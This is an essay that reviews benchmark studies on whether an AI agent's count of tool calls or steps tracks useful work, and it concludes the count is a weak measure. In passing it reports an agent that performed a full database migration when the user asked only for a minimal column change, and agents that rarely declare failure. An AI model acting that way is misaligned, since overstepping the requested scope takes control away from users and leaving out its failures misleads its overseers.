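*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared people and agents in text-based terminal programs. Tasks that took people more operations also tended to take agents more, but the two groups worked differently, pressing different mixes of keys.

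The correlations in the table use averages over several models, and *Interlock* also takes the median of each model's repeated runs. This removes much of the random variation, so the relationship for a single run is probably weaker.

The link between the number of calls and the amount of work is even weaker when the runs come from different agents. On the jobs set by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the middle half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took 26 to 44 steps, and the middle half of Claude Opus 5.5's took 128 to 205. A run of 60 steps would be longer than most of Astra's runs but shorter than most of Opus's. Sorting both models' runs by length would therefore mostly group them by model rather than by how hard the job was.

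### Useful and wasted calls

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tried to judge whether each call was worth making. They tested nine models on 2,620 conversations in which a simulated user made three requests, on topics such as sports schedules or phones. A language model then sorted the calls into four categories. The examples below apply the categories to the bug fix.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
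|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Adds information on a short path to the answer | Running the tests to see which dates fail |
| Redundant | Repeats earlier work or was avoidable | Reopening a file that hasn't changed |
| Justified attempt | Made sense at the time but produced nothing useful | Opening a likely file that turns out to be irrelevant |
| Justified retry | Repeats a call that failed or gave an incomplete result | Rerunning a test after the connection dropped |

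The separate category for justified attempts matters because an agent can't know in advance which file contains the bug. The judge therefore had to assess each call by what the agent knew when making it, not by what the call returned.

Gholami and colleagues use this sorting to compute an efficiency score, which they report instead of the number of calls in each category. The table shows five of the nine models.

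| Model | Calls per conversation | Efficiency (0–1) | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.6 | 0.70 | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.60 | 69.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.7 | 0.49 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6 | 0.43 | 57.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.4 | 0.44 | 67.9% |

Across all nine models, those that made more calls almost always got lower efficiency scores (rank correlation −0.97). But calls had almost no correlation with resolved requests (−0.03). GLM-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini both made many calls, but only GLM-5.2 resolved many requests.

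Few calls can also mean that an agent did little work. GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3% of opening requests without using any of the supplied tools, and it resolved only 44.3% of those. The scoring rules give full marks for efficiency to an agent that makes no calls, even if it should have made some.

For coding agents, a more concrete test is whether people keep the code. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code survived into developers' commits. Agents rewrote about 8% before the commit, and people deleted about 30%. An edit adds the same amount to the number of calls whether the developer keeps it or later discards it.

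The survival rate is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. It was higher when agents wrote nearly all the committed code (65.0%) than when people and agents shared the writing (55.9%), but Baumann and colleagues note that this may be because people checked the code less closely. The rate leaves out the quarter of sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, even though the agent might have helped by explaining a program or finding a bug.

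The figure has also changed as the collection has grown. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 44% from an earlier release with about 6,000 sessions. The agents may have improved, or the newer sessions may come from different projects and products.

Some calls do work that the user did not want. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent for a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column. The agent made extra calls to carry out a full migration procedure.

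### Successful and failed attempts

Successful attempts are usually shorter than failed ones, the opposite of what we would expect if more calls meant more useful work. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, failed attempts took 22 more steps than successful ones with SWE-agent, 44 more with OpenHands and 74 more with Prometheus. In *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, failed runs took 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful ones in all but one type of task.

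The same pattern appears within a single run. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), human reviewers judged that 59.8% of desktop agents' steps made progress toward some part of the task. The parts that agents completed took 6.2 steps on average, compared with 18.8 for those they attempted but couldn't feasibly complete.

An agent stops when it succeeds, but a failing agent may continue until it reaches a limit. In *EngiWorld*, 57% of runs on tasks that required several programs used up all their turns, and agents rarely declared that they had failed. The average number of turns therefore mostly reflects the failed runs.

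Differences between tasks explain some of the gap too. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so failed attempts would be longer on average even if extra steps did no harm. *ProjDevBench* found a rank correlation of −0.67 between turns and scores across problems, which is consistent with difficulty driving both.

The relationship nearly disappears when researchers look at one agent at a time. For each of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested, the correlation between the number of steps in a run and its score was between −0.15 and 0.17. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 unsolved research projects that scientists had proposed. Within one agent, the association between the number of steps and the share of project-specific requirements met was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.19.

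Agents in that study achieved similar results with very different step counts. Kimi K3 took a median of 4,409 steps and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 261, yet each met just over half of the project-specific requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro also ran the longest, with a median of 19.5 hours. Part of the 17-fold gap in steps comes from harnesses that record steps differently.

The correlation between steps and success can be near zero even when steps are useful. Failed runs can be short because the agent gives up early, or long because it repeats itself without making progress. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* found both kinds. If most successful runs fall in between, the short and long failures roughly cancel out in the correlation.

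Changing the limit on steps is a better way to find out whether extra steps help. Li and colleagues did this with five models on coding tasks. For GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, raising the limit from 10 steps to 40 helped much more than raising it from 40 to 150. GPT-5 solved 38.7% of the tasks with a limit of 10, 47.1% with 40, and no more than that with 150. Qwen solved 9.8%, 28.9% and 32.1% at the same limits. Going from 40 steps to 150 more than doubled Qwen's token use for a gain of about three percentage points.

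The effect also depends on the model. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting on designing software specifications, and found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between tool calls and scores. As the reasoning setting increased, calls and scores tended to rise together for Claude models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, more calls went with lower scores.

### Why a better model may need fewer calls

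A more capable model is more likely to get a repair right on the first attempt. In the bug fix, the agent makes five calls to find the code and run the tests, then three calls for each attempt (two edits and another test run). If each attempt works with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

expected calls = 5 + 3/p

A model that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 8.3 calls on average, one that succeeds half the time needs 11, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs 17. All three complete the same repair, but the weakest makes about twice as many calls as the strongest. A better model may also guess correctly where the fault is and skip some of the first five calls.

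The two Claude models in *OSWorld 2.0* fit this pattern. With one call per step, Opus 4.8 made 40% fewer calls than Opus 4.7 but completed more tasks (18.5% compared with 13.9%). It also wrote 72% more text and cost about twice as much, so it probably did more of the work by reasoning between calls. A company that upgraded from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 could see calls per turn fall while computing effort and useful results rose.

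A better model may make more calls than a weaker one because it runs extra checks or persists with a job the weaker model would abandon. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* found that stronger models explored more broadly. A change in the count after an upgrade is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of what the agent achieved.

### Large groups and single sessions

Defenders of the count can accept most of this and still argue that harder tasks take more calls on average. Even a weak relationship can be enough to compare large groups of sessions, because random differences between sessions average out.

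Suppose one team gives its agent slightly harder jobs than another, and this raises its average count by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much sessions typically vary). If counts follow a normal distribution, the chance that the team with harder jobs has the higher average is:

| Sessions from each team | Chance of ranking the teams correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 100 | 92% |
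| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Comparing one session from each team is barely better than a coin toss at telling which team has the higher count, but comparing a thousand from each will almost certainly rank them correctly. Real counts include a few extremely long runs, so the teams would need more than a thousand sessions each to be equally sure.

However, a larger sample removes only random differences. Claude Code can take far more calls than OpenCode for the same repair, so if the team with harder jobs used OpenCode and the other used Claude Code, the ranking would probably be wrong. More sessions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The defense therefore works only for groups that use the same model, tools and harness.

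A higher average may come from failures. *EngiWorld*'s tasks with several programs took 2.2 times as many turns as those with one program, which may be because they were harder. But they also had a higher turn limit, and most of their failed runs used all of it. An analyst could check for this by comparing only successful sessions or by reporting the success rate next to the count.

The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow use of the count as a measure of work. If a team keeps the same setup and its average number of calls per turn rises over thousands of sessions, its agent is probably using more tokens, and the jobs have probably become larger or harder. The team would have to look at the results to find out whether the agent also finished more jobs.
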